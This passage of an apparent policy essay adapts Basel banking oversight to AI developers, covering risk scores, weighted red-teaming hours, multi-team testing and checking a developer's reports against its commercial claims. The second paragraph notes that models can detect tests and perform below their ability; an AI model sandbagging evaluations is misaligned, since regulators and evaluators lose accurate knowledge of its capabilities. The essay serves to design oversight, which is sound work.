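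A developer's result is much harder to check than a bank's. The German register contained more than 66,000 lending relationships in 2008, and a trading model produces a forecast that officials can check every day. A developer may release only a handful of important models a year. If none of them contributes to a catastrophe, the developer may have judged the risk correctly or been lucky. A mistake is also harder to absorb. A bank's capital covers a loss whatever caused it, even if the bank's forecast was wrong, but most AI safeguards work only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

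Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adapting six Basel III mechanisms for models that developers use internally. One measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and reach. A higher result would require stronger controls, such as more audits or tighter network isolation. But a developer that scores its model's autonomy at 0.3 when 0.6 would be fair halves the result. Basel II had the same weakness. Even an honest developer may report too little risk, since models can detect tests and perform below their ability.

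Another of Mehta's measures counts the hours experts spend trying to break a model, and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. A total of 1,000 hours would count as 1,000 with full access, but as 200 with only an ordinary user's access. The weights are placeholders, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer. Still, a regulator can verify hours and access far more easily than the probability of a disaster.

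Regulators could also borrow the methods of the banking studies. Several teams could test the same model, as several banks assess the same borrower. The developer knows its model best, so its tests should draw out the most ability. If its own team repeatedly measures less ability than outsiders do, regulators would have reason to investigate. Some safeguards also produce outcomes often enough to check forecasts against them. A developer could forecast how many of 10,000 attempts to misuse a model will get past its filters, and an outside team could then make the attempts.

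Officials could also check a developer's reports against its other decisions, much as the German interest rates showed what banks believed when their own money was at stake. A developer makes similar decisions when it tells customers how well a model finds software flaws, sets the price of that service or restricts which of its own staff can use the model. If it sells a model as an expert hacker but reports to the regulator that the model has little hacking ability, officials can ask why before an attack happens.
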